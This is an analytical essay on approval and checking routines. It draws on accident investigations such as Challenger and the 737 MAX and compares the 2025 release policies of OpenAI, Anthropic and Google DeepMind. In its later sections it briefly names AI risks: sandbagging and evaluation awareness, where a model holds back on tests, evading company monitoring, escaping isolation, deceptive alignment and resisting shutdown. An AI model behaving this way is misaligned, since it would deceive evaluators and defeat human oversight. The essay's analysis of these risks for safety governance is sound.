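With seven machines, the testers could make 105 attempts and would catch a dangerous model about 88% of the time. The analyst receives a result on the fifth day whether the test catches most dangerous models or fewer than half of them, so the coordination works equally well in both cases. The developer has to buy the machines or move the deadline and accept the disruption.

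The testers then rehearse with two older models whose abilities they already know. The analyst takes part because the old pass mark was a percentage of correct answers, which can't be applied to a test that counts successful break-ins. The testers agree that an alarm from either test goes to the executives, then run both at the next real review. If only the old test counted during this period, the developer would be releasing models based on a test it already distrusted.

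They also ask what colleagues learned from the old test without any procedure requiring it. For example, a tester who read the written answers may have phoned the security team whenever an answer looked odd. Nobody reads the answers in the automated test, so those calls would stop. The developer can ask someone to read a sample of the model's attempts and make the calls part of that person's job.

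The new test would still come too late to prevent any harm from internal use before the review. To test sooner, the testers would need an earlier version of the model, and the people training it would have to tell them when that version was ready. The two groups had never worked together in this way, so both would have to practise the hand-off, as the surgical teams did.

### What revision costs

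Frequent revision makes it harder for people to predict one another. If the testers change the cyberattack test before every review, the analyst can't tell whether a higher score means a more dangerous model or an easier test. Running the old and new tests on the same model can settle this for one revision, but doing it every time nearly doubles the testers' work. Frequent revision also gives people less practice with each version. In the earlier example of a competency trap, a better procedure needed nine uses to make up for its early losses. A company that replaced its procedure after every four uses would repeat those losses with each replacement.

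Feldman suggests that people who perform a routine more often might change it more quickly, but might also find it harder to change if the next performance begins soon after the last. A developer could collect minor improvements and introduce them together on a fixed date, so that everyone has time to prepare. If the routine is known to miss a danger, however, it would be unwise to wait until that date to fix it.

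Local adjustments create a different problem, because people in one place may regard an adjustment as ordinary good sense while people elsewhere find it highly unusual. Feldman and colleagues note that people performing a routine may not realise they have varied it. They cite research by Berente and colleagues (2016) in which an attempt to impose common controls across an organisation led to many different unplanned local adaptations.

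Variations can accumulate quickly. Suppose five teams use the same test, and each has a 20% chance per year of adjusting it without telling the others. The chance that all five still use the original version is about 33% after one year and 11% after two. Once the versions differed, the teams' results would no longer be comparable, even though a report might list them under the same heading. In *The Dynamics of Drift in Digitized Processes*, Pentland and colleagues (2020) used a simulation to show that small variations people retained from one performance to the next could suddenly make a process much more complicated, without any change outside it.

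NUMMI had a way of limiting drift. In *Time-and-Motion Regained*, Adler (1993) describes how its workers timed and designed their own jobs, then compared their methods with those of the team doing the same work on the other shift. The two teams agreed on one method, which became the standard for both until somebody proposed a better one. Testers in different offices could do the same, but an office with a better test would have to wait for the others to agree before using it.

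## Accident investigations of approval and checking procedures

Most of the organisations in the field studies lost only money or time when a routine no longer fitted the risks, whereas accident investigators examine routines that failed to prevent deaths. Investigators can also get evidence that visiting researchers rarely see, such as cockpit recordings, internal emails and sworn testimony. But they know the outcome before they start, which can distort their account of what happened.

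### A checklist in a snowstorm

On 13 January 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in a snowstorm, hit a bridge and fell into the frozen Potomac River. Seventy-four of the 79 people on board died, as did four people on the bridge. *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the recovered cockpit recording to reconstruct what the pilots said and did.

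After starting the engines, the first officer read out a checklist and the captain answered each item. The purpose of such a list is to catch switches in the wrong position. At 15:38 the first officer called "anti-ice", and the captain replied "off". Snow was falling, and the temperature was about −4°C. The NTSB noted that the answer seemed to come without hesitation, and found no evidence that either pilot even considered using the engine anti-ice system. The consequences were as follows:

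1. Ice blocked a pressure probe at the front of each engine.
2. The main thrust gauge shows the pressure at the back of the engine divided by the pressure at this probe. With the probe blocked, the gauge read too high.
3. The pilots set the throttles so that the gauge showed the planned ratio of 2.04. The true ratio was about 1.70, which meant that each engine produced roughly a quarter less thrust than they intended.
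4. Snow and ice on the wings reduced lift and increased drag, so the aircraft needed the missing thrust to keep climbing.

*Habitual routines in task-performing groups* (Gersick and Hackman, 1990) uses this exchange as an example of a habitual routine, a pattern of behaviour that a group repeats in a given situation without explicitly choosing it over the alternatives. A group following such a routine can mistake a new situation for a familiar one. "Off" is the right answer in warm weather, and these pilots had little experience of flying a 737 in other conditions. The captain had made eight take-offs or landings in freezing, wet conditions since becoming a 737 captain, and the first officer had made two since joining the airline.

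The recording supports this explanation only partly, because the pilots talked about ice for much of the next quarter of an hour. The captain stayed close behind another jet, hoping its exhaust would clear his wings. The first officer noticed that the gauges for the two engines differed, but attributed this to the other jet's hot exhaust. A general warning about ice would probably have changed little, since the pilots were already watching the wings but had not connected the danger with the engines.

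The written rule may also have contributed. The manual required engine anti-ice in icing conditions, but under its definition, snow was "wet", and therefore an icing condition, only at −1°C or above. A captain who had consulted the manual might still have answered "off". The NTSB thought that the slippery ground and the snow sticking to the wings should have led the crew to treat the snow as wet anyway. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the US aviation regulator's page on the accident, describes the old wording as unclear about use on the ground. Revised manuals require engine anti-ice on the ground and in flight when the temperature is 10°C or below and there is visible moisture of any kind.

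The anti-ice check also came early, because it was on the checklist for use after starting the engines but not on the one for use before take-off, which the crew completed 21 minutes later. The NTSB did not count this as a cause because it expected an experienced crew to check anti-ice in such weather anyway, but it recommended that airlines review their checklists. A release review has the same weakness if testers assess a model before its developer connects it to new tools and nobody repeats the assessment afterwards.

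Several people had a chance to notice that something was wrong. The first officer, who was flying the take-off, said repeatedly that the readings didn't look right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty," referring to the airspeed. The NTSB calculated that the plane could have stopped safely even at 120 knots. Boeing and the regulator had known for more than ten years that 737s could pitch up sharply after take-off with ice on their wings, but had only issued advice to pilots.

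The routine still coordinated the pilots, who made the calls and replies in the right order and promptly acknowledged the controllers' instructions. But the checklist did not specify what the captain had to do if his colleague doubted a reading. A hand-off on the ground had a similar gap. A mechanic selected a mixture with at least 30% de-icing fluid, but later tests showed that the truck delivered about 18%, because someone had replaced its nozzle with an ordinary one. The truck had no instrument to show that the mixture was weaker than selected. The NTSB could not establish whether the weaker mixture contributed to the crash.

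### How NASA came to accept damage

NASA's flight readiness reviews were much more deliberate than a cockpit checklist. Before each space shuttle launch, contractors certified their parts of the vehicle to the NASA centre in charge of them. The centre then reported to the shuttle programme's managers, who reported to headquarters. The reviews were supposed to catch any problem that engineers had not resolved.

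On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA and the contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

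The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this could happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process the normalisation of deviance: people come to accept results that depart from what they originally expected, until those results become the new standard. At NASA, she found a sequence that repeated itself:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they discovered that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
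2. Somebody officially acknowledges that the risk is greater than expected.
3. The engineers review the evidence, with new tests and calculations.
4. They conclude that the damage is tolerable within certain limits, and the organisation officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which seems to confirm the conclusion.

The fourth step changes the standard for the next flight. The ring in 1981 had lost about 0.05 inches, and tests suggested that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal. Engineers could then compare later damage with this limit instead of the original expectation of no damage. If the damage was worse or appeared in a new place, they could repeat the analysis and widen the limits. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected to the claim that a ring eroded by a third of its radius had a safety factor of three. Because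 the design called for no erosion, he thought any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

According to the Presidential Commission, NASA had classed the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters as "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no back-up and their failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after one primary seal had failed, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which should have prevented further flights until the problem was dealt with. Managers then waived the constraint for one flight after another. The readiness review for Challenger's last flight identified no problems with the boosters.

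Vaughan found that managers mostly followed the rules, and that waivers were a legitimate part of the procedure, although she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the launch schedule. Normalisation of deviance therefore differs from deliberately cutting corners, and an auditor who checks only whether people followed the procedure can miss it. The orderly reviews may even have contributed to it, because managers at each level could rely on the work of the level below.

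The main change on the last flight was the weather. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers questioned the evidence, which earlier reviews had not treated as a reason to stop flying, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion. The usual coordination partly failed, because engineers argued openly against the launch, but the established procedure gave their managers the final decision.

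Seventeen years later, normalisation of deviance contributed to the loss of another shuttle. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from Columbia's fuel tank hit its left wing during launch. The shuttle broke apart on its return two weeks later, again killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which it had usable pictures, although the design requirements did not permit this. Staff repaired the damage after each flight and gradually came to think of foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers asked for an investigation, but launched two more missions, the second of which was Columbia's, before it was finished.

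In this case, the risk may hardly have changed. Foam had been coming off since the early flights, and a large piece could have hit a vulnerable part of the wing on any of them. But staff had come to see foam loss as part of a normal flight. An organisation that reconsiders its reviews only when the outside world changes could therefore miss a danger it has learned to ignore through its own past approvals.

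### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

NASA's engineers analysed the O-rings repeatedly. Boeing substantially changed a feature during development but did not update the formal assessment of its danger to match.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the design changed:

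| | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| When MCAS could act | In unusual manoeuvres at high speed | Also at low speed |
| Signals that set it off | A steep angle to the airflow and a high load on the aircraft | A steep angle alone |
| Most it could move the stabiliser each time | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Safety assessment in aircraft certification is supposed to catch failures that could cause a crash and to ensure that the safeguards match them. The order of decisions was roughly as follows:

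1. Boeing assessed the original design and rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.
2. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked by email whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS.
3. In early 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed. In March, Boeing approved the revised design.
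4. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.
5. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on an aircraft. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The stabiliser could move just under 5° nose-down. MCAS would have had to act about eight times in a row to move it that far at the original limit of 0.6° per activation, but only twice at the revised limit of 2.5°. The stabiliser moved at about 0.27° per second, so a pilot who intervened after four seconds would have had to correct about 1.1°, while one who took ten seconds would have had to correct the full 2.5°. Under the original limit, both would have had to correct only 0.6°. The revision therefore made the rating depend much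 more on the assumption that pilots would react quickly. Boeing had reason to doubt that assumption, because in a 2012 simulator test one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's engineers considered the larger movement but kept the old rating, without fully reassessing what would happen if MCAS acted repeatedly on a faulty reading while other warnings distracted the crew. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (2020) found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the increase, but key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not. Even the technical pilot who had asked for MCAS to be left out of the manual was surprised when he encountered it at low speed in a simulator that November, and he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators.

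Boeing supplied documents, the FAA approved them, and the aircraft received its certificate, but different groups were working from different versions of MCAS. When Boeing revised the system, it kept the same heading and hazard rating, so the paperwork gave readers no sign that they needed to look again. The earlier advice to keep hand-offs fixed during a revision therefore needs a qualification. If colleagues receive the same form with the same rating, someone has to tell them that the system it describes has changed.

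Boeing could have used a revision trigger, such as a rule that any increase in an automatic system's authority reopens its hazard assessment. This rule would have been easy to apply because the increase in MCAS's authority, from 0.6° to 2.5° of stabiliser movement, was documented. AI developers have a harder task because they can record that they have given a model new tools but may not know how much more it can do with them.

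### The Nimrod's safety case

The British Ministry of Defence ordered a fresh assessment of the Nimrod, a surveillance plane that had entered service in 1969. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped into a compartment containing a very hot air duct.

The hazard had developed in stages. The original design put one hot duct close to fuel pipes. A conversion around 1979 added a second, and in-flight refuelling equipment, first fitted in 1982, created new ways for fuel to escape. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems drew up a safety case for the aircraft on behalf of the Ministry. The safety case was meant to find hazards of this kind, including any that earlier modifications had introduced.

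Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government appointed to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. On that assumption, the only remaining task was to document that the aircraft was safe. BAE had identified fire in the compartment as a hazard but wrongly judged it improbable. It had also left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and according to Haddon-Cave it did not make this clear to the Ministry when it presented the work as complete.

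A long record without accidents is evidence of safety, but only for the conditions in which the aircraft flew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes 100,000 flights without a fire of this type, and that only 500 of those flights include refuelling in the air. As a rule of thumb, $n$ flights without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, any risk above about $3/n$ per flight. The whole record would seem to show a risk below about 1 in 33,000. But if the fire can start only after refuelling in the air, only those 500 flights are relevant, and they rule out only risks above about 1 in 170. Similarly, a developer's record of harmless chatbots provides little evidence about the safety of a model that acts for hours without supervision.

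The people who had to accept the safety case were best placed to notice the problem. The Ministry's project team did not examine it closely enough, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without checking it properly. A further warning came in November 2004, when a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Staff investigated that incident, but nobody went back to check whether the safety case's judgement about the compartment was still credible.

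The coordination again looked sound to outsiders, because three organisations held meetings, exchanged reports and signed for their part of the work. But each could assume that another had done the difficult checking. An independent adviser can weaken a review by signing without having read the evidence, if the signature reassures everyone else.

### Hindsight and safe flights

One objection to all these accounts is that the investigators knew what had gone wrong. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers had known, or "should have known", that the joints were hazardous. After an accident, it is easy to say that managers should have known, because the one relevant warning stands out from all the others they received.

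Knowing the outcome can influence even expert judgement. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge whether the care in a series of cases had been appropriate. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care as appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

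Investigators examine only organisations that had accidents, which causes a problem separate from hindsight. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 organisations answer their checklists by habit, and that the habit makes no difference to safety. If 1% of the organisations have an accident, investigators will examine ten accidents and find the habit in six. If the habit instead doubles the risk, from 1% to 2%, they will examine 16 accidents and find it in 12. They find the habit in most accidents either way. To tell whether it raises the risk, they would have to distinguish a share of 60% from one of 75%, and also know how common the habit is among organisations that had no accident.

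Such habits can be very common. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Dismukes and Berman observed 60 ordinary airline flights and recorded 899 departures from procedure, about 15 per flight, including 194 in the use of checklists. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) found failures to monitor or challenge a colleague in 31 of 37 accidents. That figure alone does not show that these failures caused the accidents, because crews also failed to monitor properly on many of the flights that Dismukes and Berman observed, none of which crashed.

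By 2003, the space shuttle had more than 4,000 items whose failure could contribute to its loss, and NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of them. A waiver for the O-rings would therefore not have seemed extraordinary to a manager in 1985. This makes the managers' behaviour easier to understand, but it is also a criticism of the procedure, because a warning that applies to most critical parts does not help anyone decide which part needs attention.

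### Evidence from before the accident

Documents written before an accident show what particular people knew at the time, without relying on their memories or on an investigator's hindsight about what was obvious. NASA imposed its launch constraint six months before Challenger's last flight. The Boeing engineer asked about a single sensor nearly three years before the first 737 MAX crash. The open hazards were on record two years before the Nimrod caught fire.

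Investigators have to choose which documents to quote, and a large engineering project produces many warnings about things that never go wrong. A fair reconstruction therefore has to include those warnings too, along with the reasons people gave for carrying on. Vaughan did this for the O-rings by following the engineers' decisions in the order they made them. Her account is less critical of the individuals than the Commission's, but it gives more reason to worry about the routine, because replacing those individuals might not have changed the result.

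Investigators can also explain the same documents differently. The House Committee on Science and Technology had direct access to the Commission's entire database. It concluded that the main problem had been poor technical decisions over several years, whereas the Commission had put more weight on poor communication and flawed procedures. The difference matters because a better reporting line might have saved Challenger if senior managers had not heard about the O-rings, but probably not if they had heard enough and still misjudged the danger.

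Comparing accidents can eliminate some general explanations. Inexperience may help to explain Flight 90, but it isn't a necessary cause, because NASA's engineers had studied the joints for years. An absence of doubt can't explain all the failures either, because Flight 90's first officer, Thiokol's engineers and a Boeing engineer all raised concerns. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, changed managers and set up a new safety office, yet it came to accept the foam problem through a similar sequence of steps before the Columbia accident. This makes it less likely that Challenger was lost only because of a few people's bad judgement. But a feature that all the accidents share could be just as common in operations that had no accident, so comparing accidents with one another can't show how much any feature adds to the risk.

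For that, investigators need cases in which nothing went wrong. The decision to launch Challenger illustrates the point, because managers discussing the cold looked only at earlier flights with O-ring damage. Those seven flights had taken place at joint temperatures between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The Presidential Commission later plotted all the flights, including the undamaged ones:

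| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been

$$\frac{7}{24}\times\frac{6}{23}\times\frac{5}{22}\times\frac{4}{21}\approx 0.3\%$$

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission knew what to look for, and someone who searches for a dividing line afterwards can usually find one that makes the pattern look stronger. But the undamaged flights were on record before the launch, so the managers could have made the comparison that evening. It would have supported the engineers who wanted to wait.

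After the Flight 90 crash, the NTSB learned of other 737 crews who had encountered blocked engine probes. In a few cases, the main gauge had shown the planned thrust, as it did on Flight 90, but the crew noticed that the other engine instruments were reading low and abandoned the take-off. At least one crew continued with too little thrust, realised during the climb that something was wrong, and turned on the anti-ice system. A blocked probe was therefore not enough to cause a crash, and crews could catch the problem by comparing instruments. The NTSB recommended that training and procedures emphasise such checks. Nobody knows how often these checks fail, however, because a crew that took off with a blocked probe and never noticed would have had nothing to report.

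## The written release policies of AI developers

Outsiders who study how AI developers approve releases usually have only the written procedure. From it they can learn what a company promised and which dangers it had in mind, but not what its staff did when deciding whether to release a particular model. Investigators of a crash, by contrast, can compare a company's written procedure with recordings, emails and testimony.

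Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three companies revised their policies during 2025. The 2025 versions are the best public record of what each company assumed about danger before the incidents of 2026 tested those assumptions.

### OpenAI's framework, step by step

OpenAI (2023) issued its first Preparedness Framework as a beta version. Staff were to grade each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower, and to develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

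In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four grades with two capability thresholds. A model reaches *High* capability if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* capability if it could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

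These thresholds apply to three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Staff decide whether the framework covers the planned release. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI intends to offer to outsiders, some internal systems, and major changes to existing models. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments, decides.
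2. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. They compare the results with warning scores set in advance.
3. They send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.
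4. If the model has reached High capability, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which the harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.
5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.
6. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
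7. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's policy describes the coordination in enough detail for a tester or an adviser to learn what to produce and who needs it. But it gives no figure for how much risk may remain, and the group has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time and can decide without them, so the group has no veto.

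OpenAI also expected most releases to need few new safeguards because it could reuse earlier ones. Reuse saves work, but it can repeat Boeing's mistake of carrying an old hazard rating over to a changed system. OpenAI guards against this with a clause that reopens the assessment after any significant change that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", though someone still has to notice that the report no longer applies.

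### The same steps at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) ties capability thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the versions in force in autumn 2025 and is the source for most of the last column here.

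| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with a threshold | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research; exploratory levels for misalignment |
| What starts a full assessment | A release that might cross a threshold not already dealt with | A fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated improvements | No fixed interval; the company promises to look for dangerous levels throughout a model's life |
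| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who oversees the decision | A board committee; the board can reverse it | The board and a separate trust, which receive the decision before the company goes ahead | Not named |

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy named three internal councils involved in governance. Stelling and colleagues found that the September version left the names out. Staff may know who makes the decisions, but outsiders can no longer check whether the right people made them.

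OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in what they do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in a test, the warning score is 50%, and the testers think determined users could add 15 points. Under OpenAI's procedure, the model has not reached the warning score, so the advisory group may conclude that its capability isn't High, though it can also ask for a deep dive. Anthropic's staff have to show that a model is far enough below the threshold. They can't show this if users might reach 55%, so the company must act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

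Anthropic's rule, like the lowered threshold in the worked example at the start, catches more of the dangerous models but also produces more false alarms.

### Danger from release or theft

All these policies focus on the point when outsiders get a model, through either release or theft. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with High biological capability needs security controls during development, but safeguards against misuse only "before external deployment". Anthropic divides its safeguards into deployment standards, which cover use, and security standards, which cover theft. This focus makes sense for biological weapons, because a terrorist can't misuse a model he can't reach, but less sense for a model that can do harm by itself wherever it has tools and a network connection.

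OpenAI departed from the assumption in several places:

- A model with Critical capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.
- A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment".
- The framework covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially extend what AI systems can do.

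OpenAI warned that a model that could get round the company's monitoring, or escape the isolated environment it runs in, might undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. The company had therefore considered internal harm, but it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and promised to halt development at that level until it had. It also did not define "large-scale", so a test in which a few agents attack practice targets might not count as deployment.

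Anthropic's deployment standards apply to its own employees as well as its customers. For models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic also promised a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. From May 2025, however, the security standard for its next safety level did not cover theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the model. According to Anthropic, the earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic was writing about people, but an AI agent with standing access to the same systems would be in a similar position.

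### Tests as proof

OpenAI aimed for tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few missed dangers. It also made measurability one of five conditions for tracking a danger. This condition is practical, because nobody can enforce a threshold without a way to measure it, but it also means that a danger without a good test gets no threshold, however serious the danger is.

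Both companies allowed for the possibility that tests would understate what a model can do. OpenAI treated any single round of testing as a lower bound, because users keep finding better ways to prompt a model and connect it to tools. It also listed "sandbagging", where a model does worse in a test than it would in real use, as a subject for research. If OpenAI found sandbagging, it would look for a test that overcomes it or assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's ability. Anthropic required testers to work with versions of the model without safety training, and to allow for improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make.

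These clauses deal with under-elicitation better than with evaluation awareness. A tester who knows roughly how much scores usually rise with better prompting can add 15 points to a score. If the model has recognised the test and held back, she may not know that the score needs correcting, or by how much.

Anthropic's requirement to rule out danger helps only if staff can tell when they have failed to do so. If a model performed below its ability on a test and staff found the low score convincing, the requirement would be met even though the model might be dangerous.

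### The pace of new models

A review that ends in a chief executive's decision takes time. Anthropic aimed to finish its full assessment within about a month of finding that a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. The threshold of a fourfold rise in effective compute suited a period when large gains came from large training runs, which a company plans months ahead.

By 2025, developers could no longer safely assume that improvements would come only from major new training runs. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without such a run. It therefore built automated tests that could keep up with the faster updates, and kept the deep dives to check that those tests still measured the right things. Anthropic had no measure of how much these changes added, so it required a new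 assessment after six months of accumulated improvements.

Automated testing solves the problem of staff time, but the tests must stay valid between deep dives, which happen at the advisory group's request. OpenAI's framework covers a small update if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability, but staff may need to test the update to find that out. When OpenAI derives new models from a model already found to be below High, they ordinarily need no further safeguards unless somebody has reason to suspect a large gain in capability.

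Under a simpler rule in 2023, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version contains no such figure and leaves more to judgement. That may be the better choice if compute has become a poor guide to ability, but busy staff are less likely to overlook a fixed number.

### The list of dangers

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI described its list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive". It set up a continuing search for what it called unknown unknowns, dangers that no existing test covered. The team responsible was to report every month to the advisory group, the leadership and the board, and the report could include a case for changing the framework. This was a metaroutine, a routine for revising other routines.

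The 2025 version has neither the dedicated search nor the monthly report. Instead, OpenAI promised to review the tracked categories periodically or when it learned something significant. It also added "research categories" for dangers that did not yet qualify for a threshold, including autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards. These extend the list considerably, but they cover only dangers that someone has already identified.

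OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm that builds up slowly could fail the last condition even if it became enormous. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it applied these criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. Anthropic had left persuasion out because it thought nobody understood the capability well enough. So three companies looking at similar models treated the same danger in three different ways. It is hard to say which was right, but the disagreement shows how much the lists depend on the criteria each company chose.

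The first version of Google DeepMind's list of risks (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The February update (Google DeepMind, 2025) added an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a system deliberately undermines human control. The September version added models that might resist being shut down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). The company updates its list often, but each addition covers a danger that researchers were already discussing, so the updates are weak evidence that the company would identify a danger researchers had not yet raised.

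Anthropic's written policy required more. Before declaring a model below a threshold, staff had to make "a compelling case" that they had not missed any way the model could cause harm that carried substantial risk. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible, and a reviewer would have to decide how much searching is enough. The requirement also applied to harms related to an existing threshold, so it might not lead staff to identify a new category. The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic promised only to keep studying them, with tests either before or after release.

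### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this type, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies' policies as they stood in October 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, grouped into four equally weighted areas. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". In each area, one of two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

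In the revised version of the assessment, Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The "peer ceiling" below is the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
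| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

A typical company could therefore have tripled its score by copying its competitors. It would still have scored poorly on analysing and evaluating risks, where the best existing commitments combined reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from older industries, but that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

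Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead. But no company scored above 10% for giving measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as the highest acceptable success rate for attempts to get round them. None scored above 10% for a process to find unknown kinds of risk, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. The policies are strongest on how the review coordinates decisions and weakest on how it protects against harm. One would expect this if companies find it easier to agree on who signs off than on how much risk to accept.

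These scores need careful interpretation. The criteria are deliberately ambitious, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is doing less than others could. Companies also get credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality, so one that set its thresholds far too high could still score well for having them. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on which evidence the assessors count. Meta scored 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind, but a rival assessment that also counted companies' conduct and other publications gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

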